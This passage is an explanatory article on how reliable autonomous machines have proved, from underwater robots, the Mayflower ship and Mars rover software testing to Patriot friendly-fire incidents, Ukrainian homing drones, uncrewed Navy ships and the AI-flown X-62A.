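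The formula assumes that an old machine is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. This is reasonable for random faults in the middle of a machine's life. It underestimates the risk early on, when faulty parts and assembly mistakes show up, as with the safe mode entries that Pujari compared to infant mortality. It also fails for anything that wears out, including wheels, brakes and dusty panels. Engineers often describe wear with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk change with age. This table compares two imaginary machines with the same 20-day average, one with a constant risk and one whose risk grows with the square of its age:

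| Time without repair | Constant risk | Growing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 99.99% |
| 10 days | 61% | 91% |
| 30 days | 22% | 9% |

A machine that wears out can look far better than a more durable one in a one-day trial but do worse over a month. Even a successful short demonstration is therefore weak evidence of endurance.

### Robots under water

Underwater gliders offer some of the best statistics on machines left alone for months. A glider pumps oil in and out of a bladder to sink and rise, and its wings, rather than a propeller, turn some of that movement into forward motion. In *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014) studied more than 200 missions by European groups and found that a deep-water glider had roughly an even chance of lasting 90 days before a fault ended its mission early. If the risk of failure is constant,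 that implies a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 130 days and a 79% chance of lasting 30 days.

A glider usually isn't lost when its mission ends early. It surfaces every few hours to report its position by satellite, so people can often send a boat to collect it.

Autosub2, an uncrewed British research submarine, disappeared beneath Antarctica's Fimbul Ice Shelf in February 2005 during its second mission under the ice, where it could not surface. The official inquiry, chaired by John Strutt, could not establish a single cause. The two leading candidates were a loss of power and an unintended abort command, and the board thought the fault had most likely been introduced during manufacture or assembly.

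In open water, aborting was a sensible response to almost any fault, because the vehicle dropped its weights and floated up, and a ship fetched it. Under the ice shelf, the same response would have pinned it against ice about 200 metres thick. A minor electrical fault that might have delayed work at sea by an afternoon could therefore lead to the loss of the vehicle.

### The Mayflower's two attempts

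The Mayflower Autonomous Ship had open sky, satellite contact and a support team, but a mechanical failure ended an attempt to cross the Atlantic in June 2021. The research group ProMare and IBM built the 15-metre boat to sail from Plymouth in England to America with nobody on board. Two days after it left on 15 June, a flexible metal coupling between its generator and exhaust cracked. The solar panels could not make up for the lost generator in bad weather, so the team ordered the boat home. IBM's *The Mayflower Autonomous Ship Project* (2021) reports that the navigation software had been identifying and avoiding hazards correctly. The project's director, Brett Phaneuf, told Fortune (2021) that boats always break and that the AI was not the part that failed.

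The second attempt started on 27 April 2022. About a week and a half later, a switch on the generator failed, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Diverts After Second Mechanical Failure*. The boat diverted to the Azores, where a team member flew in to repair it. In late May the charging circuit for the generator's starter batteries had problems, and ProMare switched to a backup navigation computer and sent the boat to Halifax, Canada, which was closer than any US port. The boat arrived on 5 June after 40 days, about two weeks of which it spent in the Azores. Another vessel towed it the last 186 miles, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Completes Atlantic Crossing in Canada*.

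The Portland Press Herald's *Autonomous Mayflower reaches American shores in Canada* (2022) quotes Rob High of IBM as saying afterwards that the autonomous technology had worked "perfectly, flawlessly". IBM had an interest in saying so, but all three published faults were in the power system, which supports his claim. People ashore diagnosed the faults from a distance and decided when to turn back and where to go, so the voyage doesn't show that the software could have managed alone.

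Over the two attempts, the boat had three faults serious enough to change the plan in about 29 days at sea, or about one every ten days. At that rate, the planned three-week crossing had about an 11% chance of avoiding such a fault. Three faults are too few for a firm estimate, and the true average time between faults could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 47 days. Even at 47 days, more than one crossing in three would have such a fault.

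## Why mission teams limit autonomy: computing, testing and the cost of loss

After the Mayflower's first failure, ProMare brought the boat home, repaired it and tried again the next year. NASA can't bring a rover back from Mars for repairs, so it uses slow but dependable computers, tests new software for years and leaves some finished features switched off. These choices partly explain why rovers do less on their own than they could.

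### Slow computers that withstand radiation

Fast particles from the Sun and from outside the solar system can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. A flipped bit may only change one pixel's brightness, but it can also crash the computer. Perseverance's main processors, called RAD750s, are radiation-hardened. Manufacturers make such chips with older production methods and add duplicate circuits and error checks. The rover's main memory also stores extra bits that let the computer detect and correct a flipped bit. Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, estimate that hardened chips perform about as well as commercial chips did 20 years earlier.

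The commercial processor that finds Perseverance's position on the map, more than 20 times as fast as the main ones, is a phone chip called the Snapdragon 801. It has much less protection. The figures below come from Nash and colleagues:

| | RAD750 | Snapdragon 801 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 133 MHz | 2,360 MHz, four cores |
| Working memory | 128 MB, with error correction | 1.55 GB, without |
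| Simulated radiation errors per day | 13, corrected | about 4,300, uncorrected |

The simulation assumed the harsh radiation of a high Earth orbit. At 4,300 errors a day, the phone chip would have about nine errors in a three-minute calculation. On Mars it has completed such calculations twice in a row with identical results, so its error rate there is probably much lower.

Radiation can also do lasting damage. Each bit of the phone chip's memory is stored in a tiny capacitor, which is charged for a 1 and uncharged for a 0. The charge leaks away, so the chip rewrites every bit, usually every 64 milliseconds. After years of radiation, some capacitors may leak so fast that a 1 turns into a 0 before the chip rewrites it.

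Engineers saw signs of this in January 2025, when two runs of the same position calculation on Mars gave answers a millimetre apart. They first suspected a single radiation hit, but later runs also gave differing answers. They wrote a program that fills a gigabyte of memory with known patterns, waits up to 30 seconds and checks whether anything has changed. It found 15 unreliable bits on 18 June and 27 on 6 July. Maimone and colleagues put the total at 46 or more.

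The engineers could not replace the memory, so they use a small program to occupy the blocks that contain the bad bits and keep other programs out. The program worked in only one of its first three attempts, in August 2025, but it worked in all three attempts after the engineers reduced the amount of memory it claimed. New bad bits kept appearing, so the team also relaxed the comparison between runs. The rover now accepts a position if two runs agree to within 10 centimetres. The main computer makes this check because its memory is reliable.

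This gives the rover much of the speed of a commercial chip without using the chip for anything dangerous. The approach works because a parked rover has time to repeat a calculation. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rockets need answers immediately, so they run the same calculations on three commercial processors at the same time and compare the results. A rocket's computers, however, need to survive only a short flight.

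JPL is considering other jobs for the phone chip. After the rover grinds a patch of rock, people have to check the clearances again before it places instruments there, and the process takes four sols. Nash and colleagues think doing some of the checks on board could cut this to two. The hardened processor is therefore a less fixed limit than it seems, though engineers have to show that each new use is safe.

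### More outcomes than anyone can test

When people set the order and timing of a rover's tasks in advance, engineers can simulate almost exactly what it will do. The On-Board Planner makes this much harder because its schedule depends on temperatures, battery charge and how long each task takes.

The planner revises its schedule about 16 times in an average sol. If each revision could turn out in only two ways, a sol could unfold in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways. JPL's main software simulator runs at about eight times real speed, according to *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025), so simulating one sol takes about three hours. Simulating all 65,536 one after another would take 23 years. A three-sol plan would have 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible outcomes.

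Many of these outcomes would hardly differ, and engineers can run several simulators at once. But they can still test only a tiny fraction of the cases, and they have to hope that the rest would not reveal unexpected behavior.

### The bug that stopped Remote Agent

Remote Agent, the experimental software that ran Deep Space 1 in May 1999, had four parts. A mission manager chose the next goals from a long-range list, and a planner turned them into a schedule. An "executive" broke the schedule into commands and monitored their progress. A diagnosis program compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of its parts and suggested repairs when something failed.

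Nayak, Bernard and colleagues ran hundreds of test cases for the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment on simple, fast simulators, and found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months (*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, 1999). They managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems, so they used such systems mainly to rehearse the expected course of the experiment.

As the flight approached, the team left some bugs in on purpose because every fix altered software that had already passed its tests, and there was no time to repeat all the tests. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. The team planned the flight to avoid triggering many of the remaining bugs.

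Remote Agent took over on 17 May. It made its own plan, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids and started the ion engine. When engineers simulated a camera switch stuck on, it made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use, as JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated on Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award* describes. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut off the engine when it should have.

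Two processes inside the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. Programmers normally prevent this with a critical section, a stretch of code that one process must finish before another can interfere, but one was missing here. Whether the processes deadlocked therefore depended on which of them reached a certain point first. On Earth they had reached it in the safe order thousands of times and had never deadlocked.

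The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and a single command could switch Remote Agent off. The team collected data, stopped the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon. It quickly wrote a patch, but the mission's managers refused to send it because it had not been tested enough. They did approve a new six-hour experiment, which the team had designed and tested overnight, and it ran on 21 May with the bug still in place. The managers preferred a known bug that was unlikely to recur in six hours to a fix that might cause new trouble.

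During the second run, other software unexpectedly failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly halted the engine's startup. Remote Agent still completed the remaining tests, and JPL declared the experiment a success in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

Testing is a poor way to find deadlocks because the timing that causes one may occur only once in thousands of runs. A model checker works through every order in which the processes in a simplified model of the software can act. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that a model checker found five timing errors early in Remote Agent's development, and that the developers agreed testing would have missed them. But people had to translate the software into the model by hand, which took a lot of work, and they had not done this for the part that later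 deadlocked.

### The rule of three

A run of successes can never prove that a failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

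If a system completes n trials without a failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is probably below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 such trials.

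If Remote Agent's processes had raced 3,000 times on the ground without a deadlock, the true deadlock rate could still have been almost 1 in 1,000 races. At that rate, 100 more races in flight would have had nearly a 10% chance of causing a deadlock. Timing on the spacecraft may also have differed from timing on the test computers, which would make the ground tests even weaker evidence of the risk in flight.

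Chien reports that in the On-Board Planner's 656 sols up to September 2025, no anomaly forced the team to return to fixed times. The same rule puts the rate of such anomalies below about 0.46% per sol, or one in 220 sols. That is reassuring, but it took two years of use on Mars to establish, and no test campaign could have done so beforehand.

The rule fails on new terrain because the next trials no longer resemble the earlier ones. If Perseverance's visual odometry had succeeded 3,000 times in a row on pebbly ground, the rule would have put its failure rate below 0.1%, but it failed about 40% of the time on the featureless ground at Lookout Hill. If the type of ground determines whether the software works, the effective number of trials is closer to the number of ground types than to the number of pictures. A rover that has crossed ten types without trouble then has only ten trials, and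 the exact formula allows a chance of failure of up to 26% on the next type. Even that limit is optimistic if people chose the first ten types because they looked easy.

### Testing the On-Board Planner

JPL began the On-Board Planner's test campaign in October 2021, about eight months after Perseverance landed. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists use within 90 days of landing among the project's goals, but regular use began after 959 days.

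The delay let the testers use real plans and measurements from about 500 sols on Mars, so they dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, in which a computer varies the conditions at random over many runs. Reich and Chien write that such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. Real plans, however, cover only conditions that the rover has already encountered.

Most tests checked one ability at a time. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* gives an example in which the third of five activities could run only if the first had succeeded. The engineers made the first fail, and the planner correctly dropped the third but kept the last two in the schedule. Drives on Mars use the same kind of rule so that one failure does not cancel the rest of the sol.

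The campaign ran 182 test cases and found 59 problems, many of the hardest involving heating. By February 2025, the team had recorded only six anomalies in the planner in flight. Waldram also includes errors in procedures and in software on Earth and counts 25, none of which forced the team to stop using the planner. The ratio of 59 to six suggests that the tests caught most of the problems, though faults that nobody has triggered yet may remain.

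The planner first controlled Perseverance for about half an hour in 2023, using dummy activities that moved no part of the rover. In a later trial it ran a whole sol of real work. The team then held a full rehearsal with the test rover on Earth and trained more than 150 people. In regular use, the planner could at first change only the timing and length of activities. The team later let it change their order and add optional ones.

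Some features already installed on the rover have stayed off, and the team does not plan to use them. They would let the planner lengthen an activity when there is time to spare, aim for a preferred start time or adjust the schedule to the amount of data the rover has to send. The reasons vary, but according to Waldram, in every case the benefit did not justify the work of preparing the feature for use. Much of that work is verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its specification and does what the mission needs.

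The engineers made a similar choice during development when they left out a model they had built to predict how long each rescheduling would take. It would have reduced the time the planner wasted waiting for its own result, but the gain was too small to justify more complicated software and more tests.

### One vehicle and a shrinking team

Nash and colleagues write that on a multi-billion-dollar mission like Perseverance, "the main constraint is risk". Software updates show how much a team's caution depends on what the mission has to lose. Engineers can fix a small fault quickly with a "hot patch", which changes the running software but not the stored copy. Curiosity received 13 hot patches in its first ten years, or one every nine months, while Perseverance has received one about every 30 months. JPL runs both rovers, which are similar, but it has been more careful with Perseverance because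 that rover had to keep working so it could meet a future lander that would collect its samples.

NASA has also been more willing to try autonomy on cheaper spacecraft. An onboard planner ran its EO-1 satellite for more than 12 years from 2003. A small satellite called IPEX used the same planner for 14 months in 2013 and 2014. Ingenuity, a low-cost experiment, flew on Mars with a phone chip. Cost is only part of the explanation. Reich and Chien point out that a rover's work is also less predictable than a satellite's.

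Operators also have to trust software that changes their plans. Scientists worried about losing control of their observations, and Waldram's team told them, "YOU still control when your activities are allowed to happen". For about the first six months, a specialist in the planner joined the daily planning meetings. Waldram thinks people came to trust the planner when they saw it do what they had asked and save time and energy.

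Besides the problem of trust, mission teams can find it hard to say exactly what to delegate, which may explain some of their apparent reluctance. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who worked on Curiosity or Perseverance. They found that a plan's purpose takes shape gradually, in many conversations between scientists and engineers. It was hard to get the operators to put that purpose into words, and a planner can follow only the wishes that people have written down.

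Staff cuts give a mission team more reason to hand decisions to the rover, but they also leave fewer people to test its autonomy. According to Maimone and colleagues, recent departures cut Perseverance's robotic operations team by 53.2%, which implies a starting size of 47. Even after the project replaced some of those who left, the team was smaller by about 15 people, or a third. Staff shortages have delayed tests of the rover's new driving features.

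In January 2025, wildfires closed JPL and the rover's operations stopped for twelve days. The On-Board Planner could not continue without new lists of activities from Earth. A rover that could choose its own goals might have kept exploring.

### Are the agencies too cautious?

Ron Garret called Remote Agent "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster". In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, a talk at Google (Garret, 2012), he complained that it had not led to more autonomous missions. Nayak and colleagues had expected that it would, and wrote in 1999 that missions had become more willing to use such software. Both accounts come from people who had worked on the project for years. The later record mostly supports Garret, because 24 years passed before a planner took over the daily schedule of a Mars rover, though EO-1 shows that NASA had not given up on the idea.

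Cardoso and colleagues see the lack of assurance that autonomous software will behave as expected as a major barrier to using it. They combined model checking with monitors on a simulated Curiosity rover to check whether the software's assumptions still held while it ran. Monitors could help on new terrain, where earlier tests are least useful, but they too can check only for conditions that somebody has specified.

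Rough arithmetic helps to judge whether years of testing are excessive. Suppose a new feature would make a rover 10% more productive for its remaining five years. Delaying the feature by a year would sacrifice a tenth of a year's work, while losing the rover at the start would sacrifice five and a half years' work. The extra year of testing is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the rover by at least about 2 percentage points. Nobody has published how many of the planner's 59 problems could have endangered Perseverance, but even one serious fault could have justified the delay.

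The same numbers also support the critics. Once testing is over, a 10% gain would be worth up to a 9% risk of losing the rover, and no project manager would accept anything close to that. Managers have some good reasons, including the irreplaceable rock cores on board. A weaker reason is that they face an inquiry if a rover is lost but not if its drives are slightly shorter for a year.

The argument that mission teams are too cautious is strongest for AutoNav's old 16-degree slope limit. Simulations allowed engineers to raise the limit, and the engineers could probably have run them before the rover lost two months of autonomous driving in 2024.

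Teams can also limit the risk of new software by first running it in "shadow mode", in which the rover calculates an answer but does not act on it. JPL began testing global localization this way in December 2024, with the rover sending the calculated positions to Earth. Nash and colleagues discovered the faulty memory during these trials, before the rover had used any position from the phone chip.

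## What military systems have done when acting on their own

Armed forces have let machines act alone mainly where people are too slow or cannot get a signal through. An air-defence crew may have a minute to decide whether an object on its radar is a missile, and a drone pilot can lose the radio link seconds before the drone reaches its target. JPL, by contrast, could test global localization in shadow mode for more than a year because a parked rover loses little by waiting.

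An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Few of the systems with a public record clearly fit this definition. In most, a person chose the target, approved the shot or was ready to take over.

### Patriot and two friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at threats. The psychologist John Hawley, who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

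US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and the three people in them died.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the battery crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them and that they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but that figure covers the time from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft.

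The crew could check very little in that time. Their equipment sent the aircraft an automatic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

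The software was applying rules that people had written too broadly. The rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado on its normal descent matched them. The inquiry thought the rules should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. But their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system.

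So the first error was in perception. Hardware and communication failures then removed the checks that might have exposed it. The division of work between the crew and the computer also failed. The crew had one minute and no other information, and they had been trained to trust the computer, so they could add little to its assessment.

### The order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

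On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once a launcher was ready. Hawley thinks the interceptor found no ballistic missile when it switched on its own seeker, and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

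US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found two batteries had each mistaken the jet for a missile, and that each report made the operators more confident in the other. The Post says the command centre then ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes more of the official summary, according to which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two missiles were launched, and someone had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This wording is consistent with Hawley's version, in which the officer never meant to fire.

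If interference created the track, the agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have misled both radars. In both accounts, perception failed first. In Hawley's account, the division of work also failed, because the standby rule protected aircraft only while the officer remembered which mode the batteries were in.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that several operational tests had already revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify targets, but that the software upgrades did not fully address it and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

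The Air Force responded to the second shootdown by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The rule made further mistakes unlikely, but if Iraq had fired more ballistic missiles, approval would often have come too late to stop them. The Army later improved the software and communications and taught operators to question the system's classifications, though Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer.

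### Rare errors and even rarer targets

Two mistakes in 11 engagements is an error rate of 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so the same two mistakes mean that Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, or 0.005%.

The table shows how many friendly aircraft the system would have engaged at different error rates, assuming that it also engaged the nine real missiles:

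| Chance of engaging a friendly aircraft, per flight | Friendly aircraft engaged in 41,000 flights | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (actual) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 on average | 4% |

A system that identified 99.9% of flights correctly would have fired at friendly aircraft far more often than at enemies. This calculation is too simple because it treats each flight as one chance for error, while some aircraft passed several batteries and others passed none. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, estimated that friendly aircraft could have been sighted millions of times.

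The panel described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic", which suited it to heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, two mistaken shots would have made up about 0.2% of engagements, and hesitation could have led to many more deaths than the mistakes. The panel recommended giving operators more control because Iraq's actual attacks had been far lighter.

It also judged Patriot a substantial success at its intended job, missile defence. Other sensors confirmed eight of the nine interceptions, the ninth probably worked, and none of these missiles caused any damage or deaths. However, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles in that war.

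The system has also failed by not firing. On 25 February 1991, during the first Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours. A tiny rounding error in its software's time calculation had grown to about a third of a second, so the radar searched for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong place. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The hardware was working, and the crew had no target on the screen to judge. Like several of the lost landers, the battery relied on a false estimate. An occasional restart would have cleared the error.

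### When people made the decision

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could fire automatically, but people decided to fire.

The airliner was climbing on its normal route to Dubai. Navy investigators found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had measured the climb correctly, but members of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. An operator had also linked it to a military identification code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, and the crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

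The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had less than five minutes to decide. The investigators thought that stress and a fixation on the expected attack might have led the crew to distort what they read. The display made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude. Operators had to read the altitude as a number on a small screen and work out for themselves whether it was rising.

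The radar data, including the aircraft's height, were accurate, but people made errors in reading and relaying them. Automatic mode might still have fired on the airliner, because the system could not distinguish an Airbus from a fighter and relied on the crew to identify the aircraft.

Better equipment has not ended such mistakes. On 22 December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shoot-down and a near miss to many separate problems, some of them systemic.

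Pilots make the same kind of error. Two days after the Tornado's loss in 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar because he believed it had targeted him. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

None of this shows whether people or machines make more mistakes of this kind. A comparison would require a count of the times each correctly held fire, and no military has published one.

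### Drones that lose their radio link

Both sides in Ukraine use small explosive drones that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the video, the control signal or both. Terminal homing lets the drone finish the attack without either. The pilot marks a target while the link still works, and the software tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it.

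Homing covers only the final several hundred metres of the flight, according to *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media. Some drones can also reach the target area without satellite signals. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that navigate by recognising landmarks, the same general idea that guided Perseverance to its landing site.

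CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that such drones typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. A drone that homes in on a tank its pilot has marked is carrying out the pilot's choice, so it is closer to automation than autonomy. But once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

Homing works some of the time. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex describes hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, which he says he could not have done without AI guidance. The newsletter Trench Art reports that the technology spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026. Horowitz's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* lists greater autonomy to counter jamming among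 the innovations that reversed recent Russian gains.

Another pilot, Bohdan, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" and did poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. That is a weakness in perception, whereas homing is meant to solve a communication problem.

Measured hit rates are much harder to find than success stories. An unnamed Ukrainian official said in 2024 that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The Ukrainian manufacturer The Fourth Law has claimed that its guidance module produces up to four times as many successful strikes. A hit rate can quadruple only if it starts at 25% or lower, so a fourfold gain is impossible for the average drone in the official's figure. Units with rates that low probably exist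 where jamming is heavy or pilots are new.

The Hornet, a longer-range drone, can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, according to Janes (2026). That makes it closer to an autonomous weapon system than a drone that follows a marked target is. A defence source told Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Those figures don't measure how many drones hit or how often a person had picked the target.

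The best-known figure for the Hornet's success rate is "above 80%", which Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* traces to a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. The channel has no obvious reason to overstate a Ukrainian weapon's success, though it may want to alarm its own side so that they improve their defences. Russians on the ground are also more likely to see the drones that arrive than those that get lost on the way, which would push the figure up.

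Independent analysts have published hit rates for a different weapon, the long-range Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* gives a hit rate for December 2025 of 17.27% including decoys and 28.21% excluding them. In some of the largest attacks and those deep into Ukraine, only about 8% of the strike drones got through, compared with 70–80% on days with 100 to 200 drones.

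Most of these drones fly to a programmed location, so the figures provide little evidence about AI homing. They do show how much the hit rate depends on the defences and the size of the attack. A fair test of homing would use the same drones against similar targets under similar jamming, with the homing software switched on in a random half of them. Neither Ukraine nor any manufacturer appears to have published such a test.

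### Uncrewed ships

Between August 2023 and January 2024, four uncrewed US Navy ships sailed a combined 46,651 nautical miles and visited ports in Japan and Australia. They operated for up to 50 days at a time "almost exclusively" in autonomous mode, according to Navy Times' *US Navy's four unmanned ships return from Pacific deployment* (2024). The U.S. Navy's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024) makes the slightly weaker claim that autonomous systems did most of the navigation.

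These figures are good evidence that software can navigate a ship across an ocean, but weaker evidence that the ships are reliable. Seapower's *U.S. Navy Deployment Puts Leidos Autonomy on Display* reports that Leidos, which supplied the autonomy software, had put hundreds of spare parts on board two of the ships, where they would be useful only if someone was there to fit them. Nobody has published how many repairs the ships needed. The ships also averaged only about 72 nautical miles each per day over the 161 days, a distance that takes little more than seven hours at 10 knots.

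Congress had already identified the engine room as a weak point. It required the Navy to show that engines could run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance before developing large uncrewed ships. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-buying command, reports that the final engine passed, but the test was on land in Utah, without exposure to salt water or waves.

Defiant, a 55-metre ship developed for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has no provision for people on board and is designed to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention. In DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, an online log of the trials, the programme's manager says that reliability becomes the "new hardest problem" when there is no crew to maintain the ship.

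Defiant was designed to spend a year at sea. Its first ocean voyage, in September 2025, lasted five days and covered more than 1,100 nautical miles, and it sailed about another 1,000 later that month. It also took on water instead of fuel through a refuelling hose, with nobody aboard. Engineers then spent the winter in port making changes to improve its reliability, and it returned to the water in February 2026.

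The clearest test without human help was of a smaller boat, the T38 Devil Ray. In 2026 it spent 192 hours at sea off California with nobody on board and no escort, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy USV completes record eight-day autonomous mission* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops* adds that it coped with rough seas, commercial traffic and long periods of limited communication. At the Mayflower's rate of about one serious fault every ten days, a boat would have roughly a 45% chance of going eight days without one, so this single success is encouraging but could easily be luck.

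Two accidents in 2025 had other causes. During a Navy test off California in July, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat ran into its side at speed and vaulted over the deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and rescuers pulled its captain from the water.

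Reuters obtained videos of the collision and spoke to a person with direct knowledge of both accidents, who blamed software failures and human error. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. If that is right, the failures were mainly in communication and the division of work, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence. Nothing published shows whether the moving boat detected the stalled one, so perception may also have failed.

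The same report says that Ukraine's sea drones, which have driven back Russia's Black Sea Fleet, are mostly remote-controlled. The most successful uncrewed boats in combat have therefore depended on a working radio link and a human operator.

Nevertheless, the US Navy is moving its uncrewed vessels into regular service. In April 2026 it transferred Seahawk, one of the four vessels from the 2023 voyage, to the operational fleet. Ocean News' *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC* (2026), which gives Leidos's own account, reports that Seahawk has since deployed with an aircraft carrier group and that its sister ship travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Hawaii to San Diego. But the Navy does not plan to operate these ships without human support. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque (2026) told the Senate that crewed ships would secure command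 of the uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions, and that the uncrewed ships would follow the Navy's normal maintenance cycle.

### Air combat with a safety pilot

The X-62A is an F-16 that engineers modified so that a computer can fly it. DARPA and the US Air Force first let machine-learning software control it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew simulated dogfights at close range against an F-16 with a human pilot, without live weapons.

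Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the software off, though DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. This shows that the software could manoeuvre near another aircraft without alarming experienced pilots, but DARPA did not announce who won.

In an earlier contest, in August 2020, software from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator. The software won by manoeuvring, but the organisers gave it the opponent's exact position. It therefore never had to find or identify anything, and did not face the kind of perception problem that led to the Patriot shootdowns.

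Having a safety pilot aboard let engineers develop the X-62A's software much faster. They changed more than 100,000 lines of it over 21 flights in less than a year, while Perseverance's On-Board Planner went through two years of tests before it took over the rover's schedule. A bad change on the X-62A would probably have ruined one flight, because a person could take the controls, whereas on Mars the rover might have been lost.

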